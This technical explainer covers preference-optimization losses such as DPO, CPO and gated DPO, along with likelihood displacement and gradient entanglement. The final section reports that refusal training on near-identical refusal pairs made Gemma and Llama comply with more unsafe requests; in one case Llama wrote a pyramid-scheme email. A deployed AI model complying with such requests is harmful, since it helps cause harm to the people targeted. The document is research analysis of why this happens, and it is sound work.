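Razin and colleagues explain the falls by letting the representation of the prompt change during training. A language model turns the prompt into a vector h, its hidden embedding, and stores a vector W_k for each token k, the token's unembedding. The token's logit is the dot product W_k · h. For a pair of one-token outputs, the gradient of log p(w) − log p(l) with respect to h is W_w − W_l. Training therefore moves h in that direction, and the logit of any token k changes in proportion to

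W_k · (W_w − W_l)

A made-up example shows how this can raise the probability of Yes. Suppose one direction in the space encodes negation. No has the value 1 along it, Never has 2 and Yes has −1, and the vectors for No and Never are identical in every other direction. Then W_No − W_Never is −1 along the negation direction. A step of size 1 lowers the logit of No by 1, lowers that of Never by 2 and raises that of Yes by 1. If the probabilities of No, Never and Yes started at 0.85, 0.05 and 0.10, they become 0.53, 0.01 and 0.46. The loss falls because No is now 46 times as likely as Never, up from 17 times, but the model is also almost as likely to say Yes as No.

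Training also moves the token vectors, which raises the chosen token's probability, as in the linear model. Which effect is larger depends on the sizes and angles of the vectors. In all the cases in the table, Razin and colleagues found that the larger part of W_w − W_l was perpendicular to W_w, so most of the movement of h did not change the chosen token's logit and may have raised the logits of unrelated tokens.

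When two prompts have similar hidden embeddings, training on one prompt's pair also shifts probability toward that pair's chosen token on the other prompt. This can lower the probability of the other prompt's own chosen token, even when the two pairs don't contradict each other.

### Which pairs cause the most displacement?

For longer outputs, the hidden embeddings at every position matter. Let H_w be the sum of these vectors over the positions of the chosen output, and H_l the same sum for the rejected one. Razin and colleagues define the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score as

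H_w · H_l − |H_w|²

A high score means the network represents the two outputs similarly, relative to the size of the chosen output's own sum. The exact formula for the change in log p(w) multiplies each pair of positions by a coefficient that can be positive or negative. The score replaces every coefficient with 1. This is a rough simplification, because only about 69% of the measured coefficients were positive.

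The score still predicted displacement well. Razin and colleagues ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback by this score, took groups of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking, and trained a separate model on each group with DPO. The higher the group's score, the more log-probability the chosen outputs lost, and in the lowest-scoring groups the chosen outputs gained log-probability. Two simpler measures, the edit distance between the two outputs and the similarity of their final hidden embeddings, did not predict displacement. Results were similar on a second dataset and with IPO.

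The score partly measures length. If every hidden embedding were the same vector h, the score would equal n_w(n_l − n_w)|h|², where n_w and n_l are the lengths of the chosen and rejected outputs, so it would be positive whenever the rejected output is longer. Real embeddings are not identical, but over 99% of the dot products between them were positive for Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, and high-scoring pairs tended to have longer rejected outputs. Razin and colleagues therefore divided by length when they used the score to filter data for refusal training, where displacement had made models comply with more unsafe requests.

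### What the loss controls and what the network controls

Both explanations come from the same expression. Write g_w and g_l for the gradients of log p(w) and log p(l), and a and b for the two contrast weights. A small gradient step changes the chosen output's log-probability in proportion to

link weight × ( a |g_w|² − b g_w · g_l ) + λ |g_w|²

Without an SFT term, the probability of the chosen output falls when the overlap g_w · g_l exceeds (a/b)|g_w|². The overlap depends on the network and the training pair, while the loss determines a/b, the link weight and λ.

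DPO, IPO and SLiC all have a/b = 1, so for a given pair and model, the next step lowers the chosen output's probability under all three losses or under none of them, as long as their link weights are positive. Their effects can still differ over a whole run, because the link determines which pairs keep contributing to the updates and for how long. A link that stops a pair's updates at a target limits how much displacement the pair can cause, but can't prevent displacement from starting.

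With a smaller weight on the rejected output, the gradients of the chosen and rejected outputs must overlap more before the chosen output loses probability. An SFT term helps prevent this loss more as training goes on, because λ stays the same while the logistic link weight shrinks. Neither change determines which other outputs gain probability. The preference part of the step changes the log-probability of any other output y in proportion to a g_y · g_w − b g_y · g_l, so y gains if its gradient overlaps more with the chosen output's than with the rejected one's, after weighting. With equal weights, a rephrasing of the rejected output should lose probability, and Ren and Sutherland found that rephrasings did. Razin and colleagues found the sign of these overlaps hard to predict for an arbitrary long text, and they leave open where the probability goes in general.

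### The same effect in reinforcement learning

Methods that don't use preference pairs can also push down bad outputs. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method often used to train models for math, samples several answers to each problem and scores them. It then raises the probability of answers that score above the group's average and lowers the probability of the rest. These samples are on-policy, which should weaken squeezing because the model is fairly likely to write the answers it samples.

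A milder form of displacement also occurs when the outputs are sampled from the model being trained. Ren's thesis, drawing on joint work with Wenlong Deng and others, describes "lazy likelihood displacement", in which correct answers gain little probability or even lose some during GRPO training. Wrong answers to a math problem often share correct steps with the right ones, so lowering the probability of every token in a wrong answer tends to lower the probability of right answers too. The proposed remedy uses gradient overlap to find the tokens in wrong answers whose penalty has this effect, and weakens the penalty on them. It improved average scores on math benchmarks for several Qwen2.5 models. Sampling from the model therefore avoids the problem of improbable rejected outputs, but rejected outputs can still be similar enough to the chosen ones to cause displacement.

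## Can a rejected output become more likely while the loss falls?

Yes, when the chosen and rejected outputs are similar, a training step can raise the probability of both. It can also lower both, as in likelihood displacement. A loss that depends only on the gap between their scores falls in either case, as long as the gap widens. Yuan and colleagues named this coupling of the two probabilities gradient entanglement in their 2024 comparison of margin-based losses.

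### One step, three outcomes

Let g_w and g_l again be the gradients of log p(w) and log p(l). Write d_w for the total push on the chosen output (link weight times contrast weight, plus any λ) and d_l for the push on the rejected one. A small step of size η moves the parameters by η(d_w g_w − d_l g_l), so the earlier formula for the chosen output has a counterpart for the rejected one:

change in log p(w) ≈ η ( d_w |g_w|² − d_l g_w · g_l )

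change in log p(l) ≈ η ( d_w g_w · g_l − d_l |g_l|² )

The overlap g_w · g_l appears in both lines. If it is positive, making the chosen output more likely also makes the rejected one more likely, and making the rejected output less likely also makes the chosen one less likely.

DPO pushes equally hard on both outputs, so d_w = d_l = d. Subtracting the second line from the first shows that the gap grows by ηd|g_w − g_l|², which is never negative. The chosen output therefore can't become less likely while the rejected one becomes more likely, which leaves three cases. The table shows them for a made-up model with two parameters and ηd = 0.1.

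| Case | g_w | g_l | Squared lengths | Overlap | Change in log p(w) | Change in log p(l) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen up, rejected down | (2, 0) | (1, 2) | 4 and 5 | 2 | +0.2 | −0.3 |
| Both down | (2, 0) | (3, 1) | 4 and 10 | 6 | −0.2 | −0.4 |
| Both up | (3, 1) | (2, 0) | 10 and 4 | 6 | +0.4 | +0.2 |

If the overlap between the two outputs' gradients is smaller than both squared gradient lengths, the preferred output becomes more likely and the rejected output becomes less likely. If the overlap lies between the two squared lengths, both outputs become more likely when the preferred output has the longer gradient, and both become less likely when the rejected output does.

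In the last row, the usual training curves look good because the loss falls, the margin grows and the chosen output becomes more likely, but the model also produces the rejected output about a fifth more often. For someone trying to remove a behavior, this is worse than both outputs becoming less likely, which may damage good answers but does make the unwanted text rarer. The problem is visible only in the rejected output's own log-probability.

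Yuan and colleagues often found that the rejected output had the larger gradient, which makes both outputs less likely. But unlikely tokens have larger gradients, and longer outputs sum the gradients of more tokens. The risk that both outputs become more likely should therefore be highest when the chosen text is long or unusual for the model and the rejected text is short and typical of it. A developer creates such a pair by choosing a carefully written replacement over a response the model often produces.

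When each output has its own logit, a small DPO step always makes the preferred output more likely and the rejected one less likely. In the five-output example, which has separate logits, the overlap is 0.13 and the squared lengths are 0.85 for A and 1.41 for B.

### The ratio of the two pushes

Other losses push on the chosen and rejected outputs with different strengths, d_w and d_l. Let r = d_w/d_l. The chosen output becomes more likely if the overlap is below r|g_w|², and the rejected output becomes less likely if the overlap is below |g_l|²/r. Doubling r doubles the first limit and halves the second, so a larger r makes the chosen output easier to raise but the rejected output harder to lower.

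Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics*, turn the two conditions into a range for r. If ρ is the cosine of the angle between the gradients, and is positive, the outputs separate when

ρ |g_l|/|g_w| ≤ r ≤ (1/ρ) |g_l|/|g_w|

Both outputs become less likely below this range and more likely above it. The top of the range is four times the bottom when ρ is 0.5, but only 1.1 times when ρ is 0.95.

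For the both-down pair in the table, the range runs from 1.5 to 1.67, so DPO's ratio of 1 is too low. Increasing r to 1.6 by strengthening the push on the chosen output raises that output's log-probability by 0.04 and lowers the rejected output's by 0.04. At r = 2, both rise by 0.2, so the rejected output becomes more likely and the gap stops growing.

The next table gives the ratio for several losses. DPOP (DPO-positive) adds a penalty to DPO that applies only while the chosen output is less likely than under the reference model. SPPO (self-play preference optimization) separately penalizes the squared distance of log p(w) from 1/β and of log p(l) from −1/β.

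| Loss | Ratio r |
|---|---|
| DPO, and IPO below its target | 1 |
| CPO | 1 + λ/(β × link weight) |
| SLiC | 1 + λ while the hinge is active |
| DPOP | 1, or 1 + λ/β while the penalty applies |
| SPPO | (1/β − log p(w)) / (1/β + log p(l)) |
| SimPO | rejected length / chosen length |

CPO's SFT term can make the ratio r very large. With λ = 1 and β = 0.1, r is 21 at margin zero and grows as the link weight shrinks. If the two gradients are equally long, the rejected output then becomes less likely only when their cosine is below about 0.05. SLiC's ratio is smaller, at 2 for λ = 1, but once a pair's margin passes the hinge's target, only the SFT term remains, and the rejected output becomes more likely whenever the gradient overlap is positive.

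A rejected output can become more likely even in the five-output example, where the outputs share no parameters. With β and λ both set to 1, CPO pushes A up seventeen times as hard as it pushes B down, and B falls only if that ratio is below 10.6. Raising A takes probability mostly from C, and B gains slightly as C shrinks. The loss falls throughout, but B's probability rises briefly from 0.0200 to about 0.0201 before starting to fall once A's probability reaches about 0.34.

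DPOP adds a penalty only after the chosen output has lost probability. It therefore counteracts cases where both outputs become less likely, without adding to the ratio when both become more likely.

SPPO's ratio is only a little above 1 because 1/β is large. If 1/β is 1,000 and the log-probabilities are −100 and −120, r is 1.25. Yuan and colleagues' formula, used here, takes plain log-probabilities. If the loss measured each output against a reference model, both logarithms would start at zero and r would start at exactly 1.

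Yuan and colleagues expect length normalization to help when the two outputs differ greatly in length. Whether it does depends on how an output's gradient grows with its length. If all token gradients pointed the same way, the output's gradient would grow in proportion to length, and SimPO's ratio would be in the middle of the range. If they were perpendicular, it would grow only with the square root of length. For a 50-token chosen output and a 200-token rejected one, the middle of the range would then be near 2. SimPO's ratio is 4, which is too high if ρ exceeds 0.5.

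### Tests on summaries

Yuan and colleagues trained instruction-tuned versions of Mistral 7B and Llama-3 8B for one pass on the TL;DR summary comparisons, without supervised fine-tuning first. The two log-probabilities moved together from step to step under every loss, but the overall trends differed:

| Loss | Trend over the run |
|---|---|
| DPO, and R-DPO (DPO with a length penalty) | Both fell, the rejected output further |
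| SimPO, and IPO averaged over tokens | Both average log-probabilities fell |
| SPPO | The chosen output rose and the rejected one fell |
| CPO, DPOP, SLiC, and RRHF (a similar hinge loss) | The chosen output rose consistently |

These trends fit the ratios. DPO's ratio was too low to protect the chosen output, while SPPO's slightly higher ratio was enough to separate the chosen and rejected outputs. However, each loss had only one group of settings, with λ = 1 for CPO, SLiC and RRHF and λ = 50 for DPOP. A CPO run with a much smaller λ could show trends like DPO's.

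Chen and colleagues measured the ratio and its range during training in Pythia models with 410 million and 2.8 billion parameters. Under DPO and IPO, the ratio often fell below the range, and both outputs lost probability. Under CPO, which includes an SFT term, the ratio often approached or exceeded the top of the range, and both outputs gained probability. An SFT term can therefore prevent likelihood displacement but make the model more likely to write the rejected text.

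### Shared words after the difference

To find out where the overlap comes from, Yuan and colleagues trained GPT-2 small to label the sentiment of tweets. The chosen answer gave the correct label and the rejected answer gave the opposite one. In one version, the whole answer was "Positive" or "Negative". In others, both answers added the same words after the label, "sentiment" or "sentiment based on my judgement".

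Under DPO, the chosen answer gained probability in the one-word version, lost some with the short ending, and lost more with the long one. The cosine between the gradients for the chosen and rejected answers was negative for most of the one-word run. It was positive with a shared ending, and larger when the ending was longer. In a version that also had a shared opening, the gradients for "positive" and "negative" pointed in opposing directions, while those for identical words were closely aligned.

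The likely mechanism is an imbalance between the upward and downward pushes on words that both answers share. Suppose "sentiment" has probability 0.9 after "Positive" and 0.7 after "Negative", and the same parameters set its logit in both contexts. The chosen answer pushes that logit up by 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, and the rejected answer pushes it down by 1 − 0.7 = 0.3. The net push is downward, so the word becomes less likely in the chosen answer too.

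These drops are small, however. If there is only one alternative word and the two labels start out equally likely, the shared word's log-probability falls by 0.04 for every 1 that the label gains. It would take about 25 such words to cancel the label's gain, and the endings in the test had at most five. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that the measured gradients did not violate their condition in the versions with a shared ending, so the chosen answer's probability should have risen. They suggest that the small-step approximation was too loose.

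Interference between pairs is another possible reason. Each answer was correct for some tweets and wrong for others, so training on one tweet lowered the probability of the answer that was correct for another. The formula for a single pair doesn't include this effect.

### Keeping the pushes in balance

The middle of the range, r = |g_l|/|g_w|, gives the ratio the most room to fluctuate in either direction. Yuan and colleagues proposed reaching it by dividing each gradient by its length. Chen and colleagues developed a similar correction, reward calibration, which estimates the two lengths from the network's last trainable layer and rescales the gradients during training. It usually brought the ratio back into range, and the chosen output's probability held steady or rose while the rejected output's fell.

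Calibration's effect on benchmarks is harder to interpret. After one pass of DPO, Mistral-7B averaged 24.3 without calibration and 36.4 with it on six tests of knowledge, reasoning and math. But the model had scored 36.1 before preference training, so calibration mostly prevented a failed run. After two passes, the scores were 36.8 without calibration and 36.9 with it. None of these tests measures how often a model writes the rejected kind of output.

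Some losses give each output a separate penalty instead of using a margin. One that Chen and colleagues tested, DIL-BCE, is

log(1 + 1/t_w) + log(1 + t_l)

where t is again an output's probability divided by its reference probability. The pushes are 1/(1 + t_w) and t_l/(1 + t_l), so r starts at 1, as in DPO. If both outputs fall to half their original probability, r becomes 2 and favors raising the chosen one. If both double, r becomes 1/2 and favors lowering the rejected one. The loss therefore corrects drift in either direction, which an SFT term can't do. In the Mistral-7B runs it lowered the rejected output without dragging the chosen one down much. Separate penalties don't guarantee this, since another such loss, DDRO, left the range on Pythia-2.8B.

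Reducing the overlap would widen the range. Yuan and colleagues suggest learning a mask that leaves only the tokens where the two outputs meaningfully differ. The token weights in GAW-PO work similarly, protecting rejected tokens whose gradients resemble those of chosen outputs. Dutulescu and colleagues also compared each token with the averages of four groups of chosen outputs instead of one overall average, but this raised the benchmark score only from 47.82 to 47.94.

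### What the monotonicity proofs guarantee

A preference method is monotone if adding a preference for output w over output l moves the model in the expected direction. Bareilles and colleagues proved earlier that DPO is monotone, but their proof covers only the gap between the two outputs' scores, and only near a strict minimum of the loss. Gradient entanglement describes how one step affects each output separately, at any point in training, so the two results don't conflict.

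Bareilles and colleagues' analysis agrees with Yuan and colleagues' on single gradient steps. A small DPO step on one pair widens the gap between the chosen and rejected scores unless their gradients are identical. The chosen output's score is sure to rise only if |g_w|² exceeds g_w · g_l, which is Yuan and colleagues' condition. To guarantee that its probability rises, Bareilles and colleagues require its score to rise relative to every other possible output's score, and they doubt that language models meet this requirement. When they trained six Llama models with DPO, the chosen and rejected scores each rose on some steps and fell on others.

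The problem can occur without long texts or a nonlinear network. Fageot, Blanchard and colleagues (2025) give a two-parameter example in *Generalizing while preserving monotonicity in comparison-based preference learning models*. An item's score is the dot product of its features with the parameters. Item a has features (1, 0) and item b has (2, 0). A preference for a over b lowers the first parameter, so a's score falls and b's falls twice as far. If b is preferred instead, both scores rise, even though a is the rejected item.

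Monotonicity is guaranteed if each item has a separate score, but then the model learns nothing about items that were never compared. Fageot and colleagues found conditions on the features that allow some generalization while keeping the guarantee. For example, each item's score can be the sum of a score for its category and a score of its own. The features inside a language model don't provide this guarantee.

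Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, reach a more optimistic result because their theorem leaves out the overlap. Under this theorem, a DPO step makes an output more likely if its actual win rate against the outputs paired with it exceeds the win rate implied by the model's current scores. For a single labeled pair, the chosen output would then always become more likely and the rejected one always less likely. This happened in their experiment when they took one step on a single pair, although an answer similar to the chosen one also became more likely. When they took a step on many pairs at once, many chosen outputs became less likely, which they attribute to similarities between answers.

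The theorem also shows how an output that raters mostly reject can become more likely without overlap. If an output wins 30% of its comparisons but the model's scores imply only 10%, DPO raises its probability. This is correct for matching raters' preferences but not for removing the output.

Unlike comparisons, ratings measure how good or bad an output is on its own. *The Benefits of Diversity* (2026) combines the two in a scoring model and proves that lowering an item's rating never raises its score relative to a fixed zero point. The proof doesn't cover the probabilities of a language model trained on those scores.

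## Is it better to weaken the push on outputs that are already unlikely?

Weakening this push usually leaves both the chosen and the rejected output more likely than DPO would. The overall result can be better for ordinary answers, where the rejected text is often decent, but worse when the rejected text is something nobody wants the model to write.

The argument for weakening the push is that pushing an already unlikely output down further might harm good answers more than bad ones, because of the squeezing effect.

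### A constant discount

The simplest remedy multiplies the rejected output's score by a constant f slightly below 1. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, use the loss

−log σ( β log t_w − f × β log t_l )

where t is again an output's probability divided by its reference probability. The discount applies to every rejected output, rare or common, and raises the ratio of the two pushes from 1 to 1/f.

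On the first step, when the link weight is the same as DPO's, the discount changes the step's effect on log p(w) and on the gap by amounts proportional to

(1 − f) × g_w · g_l for log p(w), and (1 − f) × (g_w · g_l − |g_l|²) for the gap

Weakening the push on the rejected output leaves the chosen output more likely than under DPO if the two outputs' gradients overlap positively. It also makes the gap between the two outputs grow more slowly if the overlap is smaller than |g_l|². Yang and colleagues found that, before preference training, the first condition held in 71.4% of UltraFeedback test pairs and the second in 81.7%.

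The discount also changes the loss when the log-ratios of both outputs shift by the same amount. If both fall by 100, DPO's loss stays the same, but with f = 0.95 the discounted gap shrinks by 5, which raises the loss. With f = 1.05 the gap grows by 5, so training can lower the loss by making both outputs less likely. When Yang and colleagues tried f = 1.05 on Llama 3-8B, the model soon produced unreadable text.

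Setting f below 1 changed probabilities much more than quality. At f = 0.95, the perplexity of chosen test answers was 4.5, compared with 19.0 under DPO, so the geometric mean token probability was 0.22 instead of 0.05. But f = 0.95 did not improve scores on MT-Bench, where GPT-4o graded answers from 1 to 10. Llama 3-8B scored 6.44, compared with 6.51 under DPO, and Qwen 2-7B tied with DPO. Llama did best at f = 0.9, with 6.74, and both models scored well below DPO at f = 0.5.

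### A gate that closes on rare outputs

A constant treats a rejected answer that the model often writes like one it has almost stopped writing. Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, replace the constant with a gate, which they compute for each pair from the model's current probabilities:

gate = σ( 50 × (v − threshold) )

loss = −log σ( β log t_w − gate × β log t_l )

Here v measures how likely the rejected output is. The sequence version of this loss, Gate-DPO, uses q, the geometric mean of the token probabilities. The token version uses their 10th percentile. Training treats the gate as a fixed number when computing the gradient, so the gradient leaves out the effect of changing the gate.

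| Version | Threshold | v = 0.2 | v = 0.1 | v = 0.02 | v = 0 (floor) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence | 0.10 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.007 |
| Token | 0.005 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.68 | 0.438 |

Because v can't be negative, the gate can't fall below σ(−50 × threshold), which is 0.7% for the sequence version and 43.8% for the token version.

The two versions can treat the same text differently. Suppose a 100-token answer has 85 tokens at probability 0.9 and 15 at 0.001. Its q is 0.32, so the sequence gate stays open, but its 10th-percentile token probability is 0.001, so the token gate falls to 0.45. The rare tokens may be worth watching, since *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) traces much of likelihood displacement to a few outlier tokens whose probability drops sharply. The token version still applies one gate to the whole output, though. GAW-PO weights tokens separately,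 but Dutulescu and colleagues fix those weights before training, so the weights don't change when an output becomes rare.

### The chosen output keeps its push

The gate can also strengthen the push on the chosen output, because it shrinks the margin and so raises the link weight. Suppose β = 0.1, the chosen output's probability hasn't changed, and the rejected output has lost 26 log units. DPO's margin is then 2.6 and its link weight is 0.07, so training has nearly stopped raising the chosen output. With the token gate at its floor, the effective margin is only 1.14 and the link weight is 0.24, so the push on the chosen output is more than three times as strong as under DPO.

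The push on the rejected output is the gate times the link weight, or 0.11, which is also more than DPO's 0.07. At that point the token gate weakens this push only relative to the push on the chosen output. The sequence gate can also weaken it in absolute terms, to about 0.01 when the gate is 0.02.

Mouiche and Bahi checked this effect by tracking the average link weight on held-out pairs during training. For Pythia-410M on Anthropic's dataset, the average fell by 43.5% under DPO and by about 25% under either gate. Gating slowed the decline in seven of eight combinations of model and dataset. The exception was LLaMA-7B on UltraFeedback, where the link weight hardly declined even under DPO.

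### A target for each output

Other losses limit the rejected output's fall by giving it a stopping point. Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Cal-DPO*, add two squared terms to a logistic loss:

−log σ( log t_w − log t_l ) + ( log t_w − 1/(2β) )² + ( log t_l + 1/(2β) )²

IPO sets a target only for the gap between the outputs, while Cal-DPO sets one for each output. At β = 0.1, the targets are +5 for the preferred output and −5 for the rejected one, which corresponds to making the rejected output 1/148 as likely as it was under the reference model. If its probability falls below that level, the squared term pushes it back up.

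Xiao and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Zephyr model on UltraFeedback. It scored 34.9% on the GSM8K math problems with Cal-DPO and 21.8% with DPO, compared with 28.1% before preference training. SLiC and CPO, which both have an SFT term, reached 33.7% and 33.1%, so most of the improvement over DPO doesn't require a target for the rejected output.

Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, arrive at a similar stopping point by splitting the DPO loss in two. For one pair with margin m,

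−log σ(m) = −m/2 + ½ [ −log σ(m) − log σ(−m) ]

The first part always pushes the outputs apart with a weight of ½. The second part is smallest at m = 0, so it penalizes a gap in either direction. It doesn't depend on which output the rater preferred, so it could apply to any two outputs. DPO applies it only within the labeled pair, which is why the loss doesn't change when both outputs lose probability together.

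Guo and colleagues also compare each labeled output with everything else the model could write. They treat all the unlabeled texts as a single "hyper response", whose probability is 1 minus the total probability of the labeled outputs. Their loss for pairs, PRO-P, amounts to DPO with extra comparisons in which each labeled output ties with the hyper response. The penalty for breaking a tie grows without limit as the rejected output's probability approaches zero, so the loss is lowest at a positive probability. If the labeled pair gets half the weight and β = 0.1, a long rejected output is about 1/200 as likely at that minimum as it was before training, which is close to Cal-DPO's target.

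The hyper response doesn't determine how the unlabeled texts share their probability. Any particular long text is very improbable, so the hyper response starts with almost all the probability, and squeezing could still concentrate that probability on one text.

With the best β for each method, PRO-P raised Mistral-7B's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 to 20.2%, compared with 18.4% for DPO. Guo and colleagues tested limiting the push more directly, using single answers labeled desired or undesired. They discarded 99% of the desired answers and trained Pythia-6.9B on the remaining 1% and the undesired ones. At first the model repeated meaningless tokens and won only 5.6% of comparisons with the dataset's preferred answers. Making the second part of the loss seven times as strong raised this to 57.2%. So limiting the push can matter a great deal when nearly all the examples are undesired.

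Afanasyev and Iov (2026) go further in *SLIME* and penalize low probabilities of rejected tokens. With their settings, the penalty becomes substantial below a probability of about 0.29. Once the chosen output's log-probability exceeds the rejected one's by 1.5, the preference term is zero and only the penalty acts directly on the rejected output, raising the probability of its tokens. Afanasyev and Iov report better scores than DPO and SimPO on general chat benchmarks, but those benchmarks don't measure whether unwanted text becomes more common.

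### A comparison on a small model

Mouiche and Bahi used several of these losses, all at β = 0.1, to train Pythia-410M on about 5,000 pairs from Anthropic's dataset. The table gives the average changes in log-probability from the reference model. The gap is the chosen output's change minus the rejected one's. For DPO, the chosen outputs changed by −11.90 and the gap was 14.45, so the rejected outputs changed by −11.90 − 14.45 = −26.35.

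| Loss | Gap | Chosen | Rejected | Unrelated texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 14.45 | −11.90 | −26.35 | −27.55 |
| DPO-Shift | 14.81 | −10.60 | −25.40 | −25.07 |
| IPO | 8.48 | −0.95 | −9.43 | −7.82 |
| Cal-DPO | 7.77 | +1.03 | −6.74 | −3.02 |
| Gate-DPO, sequence | 8.48 | +1.17 | −7.31 | −1.42 |
| Gate-DPO, token | 8.90 | +1.30 | −7.60 | −3.86 |

Under DPO, the chosen outputs became less likely by almost 12 log units, while under either gate they became more likely. The unrelated texts include answers to other prompts and scrambled words. Making scrambled words less likely doesn't itself make the model worse, since nobody wants them as an answer, but it indicates how far DPO's updates spread.

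The gated model still made the rejected outputs about 1,500 times less likely (a fall of 7.31 log units), compared with about 280 billion times under DPO. But these are probabilities of exact texts, and for a 100-token answer, a factor of 1,500 is a drop of only about 7% per token. Mouiche and Bahi also scored rewordings of the rejected answers, but their tables have no separate figure for them. They didn't sample from the trained models to count how often a rejected kind of answer still appears, and they leave safety evaluation to future work.

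The gated model's gap is also much smaller than DPO's, so part of its advantage may come from having changed less during training. If DPO's changes had grown in proportion to one another, its chosen outputs would have lost about 7 log units by the time its gap reached the gated model's 8.48. That is still far worse than the gated result, although the changes may not be proportional in real training.

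IPO is a better comparison because it has the same gap as the sequence gate. At that gap, the gate protected the chosen outputs and unrelated texts better, but IPO made the rejected outputs about eight times less likely than the gate did. Cal-DPO came close to the gated results without checking whether an output was already unlikely. Most of the benefit may therefore come from limiting how far the rejected output's probability falls, regardless of the method used.

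Small differences between the gated versions mean little because results vary between sets of runs, even with the same model, dataset and training budget. In a separate set, the chosen outputs lost 4.84 log units under DPO instead of 11.90, and gained 3.50 instead of 1.17 with the sequence gate.

### When a rare output is still too common

The gate depends on probability per token, which is a poor measure of whether an output is rare enough to be safe. In the five-output example, each text counts as a single token, so B's q is 0.02. The sequence gate would cut B's push to about 2% of its ungated strength relative to A's, even though the model writes B once in 50 samples. The gate could weaken the push on short harmful answers in the same way. When a harmful answer is long, a nearly closed gate also weakens the push that spreads to similar texts.

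The results on larger models make this concern more serious. The table shows the average change in the rejected output's log-probability after training on Anthropic's dataset.

| Model | DPO | Sequence gate | Token gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | −26.35 | −7.31 | −7.60 |
| Qwen-0.5B | −30.47 | −6.37 | −6.25 |
| LLaMA-7B | −0.88 | −0.41 | +0.08 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | −10.45 | −1.58 | −0.77 |

For Qwen1.5-7B, DPO made the rejected output about 34,000 times less likely. The sequence gate left it a fifth as likely as before, and the token gate almost half as likely. There was little need for the gates with LLaMA-7B, since DPO lowered the log-probability of its chosen outputs by only 0.06. With the token gate, its rejected outputs became slightly more likely. Mouiche and Bahi also tried fine-tuning LLaMA-7B on both the chosen and the rejected answers first, as Ren and Sutherland had done with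 a smaller model. When they then applied the token gate, the rejected outputs became almost nine times as likely.

They attribute these rises to gradient overlap, which matters more under a gate because the ratio of the two pushes rises to 1/gate. Mouiche and Bahi count a smaller fall in the rejected output's probability as an improvement, and they find this improvement in 38 of 40 comparisons. Someone trying to remove a behavior might count many of these results as failures.

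The chosen outputs gained probability under gating in all eight combinations of model and dataset. Mouiche and Bahi also had GPT-4 and GPT-5.4 compare answers from gated and ungated versions of Pythia-410M and LLaMA-7B. The gated versions' win rates ranged from 52.0% to 68.7% across 32 comparisons. Each comparison used only 30 prompts, so each win rate has a standard error of about 9 percentage points. The comparisons also shared prompts, so they aren't independent. The judges chose whichever answer was closer in meaning to a reference answer, regardless of fluency. In one case, DPO's answer won by repeating the word "flat" more than 50 times in a description of the sea.

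### A remedy that leaves the loss alone

*Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) changes how training computes each step. Ordinary sharpness-aware minimization first moves the parameters a short distance in the direction that most increases the loss. It then computes the gradient there and applies it to the original parameters, which favors regions where the loss is flat. This nearly doubles the computation needed for training. Luo and colleagues limit the first move to the output layer's parameters, which adds 2% to 3% to the training time.

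They analyze a model whose internal representation stays fixed. A push against a rejected output increases the difference between the model's probabilities and a distribution that puts everything on that output. Along a direction in which the loss has curvature λ, each small step multiplies this difference by about

1 + η(λ − cλ²)

where c is zero for ordinary training and positive for the sharpness-aware version. The correction is largest where the curvature is high, which is where the difference would otherwise grow fastest. Luo and colleagues prove that, for small steps, it slows the growth of the most likely other output. Under further conditions it also slows the rejected output's fall, so this method too gives up some suppression.

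Luo and colleagues treat squeezing and likelihood displacement as the same, so Razin and colleagues' objection to explaining displacement with a fixed-representation model applies here too. But the predicted pattern also appeared in real networks (GPT-2 and Pythia-2.8B), where the method raised the probability of chosen outputs and slowed the fall in the probability of rejected ones.

On Anthropic's dataset, adding the method to DPO raised Pythia-2.8B's win rate against the chosen answers from 56.4% to 60.5%. It raised SLiC's from 54.7% to 62.2% and CPO's from 58.2% to 59.9%. But on the TL;DR summaries, a parameter shift ten times the best value lowered DPO's win rate from 34.8% to 29.9%.

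Luo and colleagues also measured refusals of harmful requests, using Gemma-2B-IT and the SORRY-Bench test. The model refused 72.3% of test prompts before preference training, 70.8% after DPO and 75.4% after DPO with the sharpness-aware method. Removing half of the training pairs by their CHES scores raised the rate to 78.5% without the method and 87.7% with it. These percentages would fit a test set of 65 prompts, in which case the method added three refusals with the full training data and six with the filtered data.

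## How have these losses fared at making models refuse or avoid harmful outputs?

Training with these losses can make a model refuse harmful requests more often, but the result depends heavily on which answers the pairs compare. In one experiment, training on pairs meant to teach a model to refuse cut its refusal rate by more than half.

### Refusal training that produced fewer refusals

Razin and colleagues tried to strengthen refusals in Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, two chat models that already refused most harmful requests. They split 435 unsafe requests from SORRY-Bench into about 370 for training and 65 for testing. For each request, they sampled two answers from the model itself, and a judge model classified each answer as a refusal or not. If only one answer was a refusal, they labeled it as preferred. Otherwise, they preferred the answer that a general-purpose reward model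 scored higher.

The models already refused so often that over 70% of the prompts produced two refusals. In one of Llama's pairs, both answers declined to write an email promoting a pyramid scheme and offered other help, in slightly different words, but Llama wrote the email after DPO.

One pass of DPO lowered Llama's refusal rate on the training prompts from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma's from 80.5% to 54.8%. The drops on the test prompts were similar. Refusal was the only goal of the training, so a tradeoff with helpfulness can't explain the drops.

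When both answers in a pair are refusals, the loss raises the probability of one wording and lowers that of a near-copy. The two gradients overlap so much that both wordings can lose probability, which can then shift to compliance, the main alternative to refusing a harmful request. Training on these pairs alone reproduced the drop in refusal rates. Training only on pairs of two non-refusals also lowered refusal rates, but the chosen answer in those pairs complies with the request, so the labels were already wrong for teaching refusal.

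The size of the drop may depend on the learning rate. One pass over the data was only about 12 updates, but Razin and colleagues tried five learning rates and used the largest at which the loss still fell, which was 50 times the rate in their UltraFeedback experiments.

### An SFT term, a different link or different pairs

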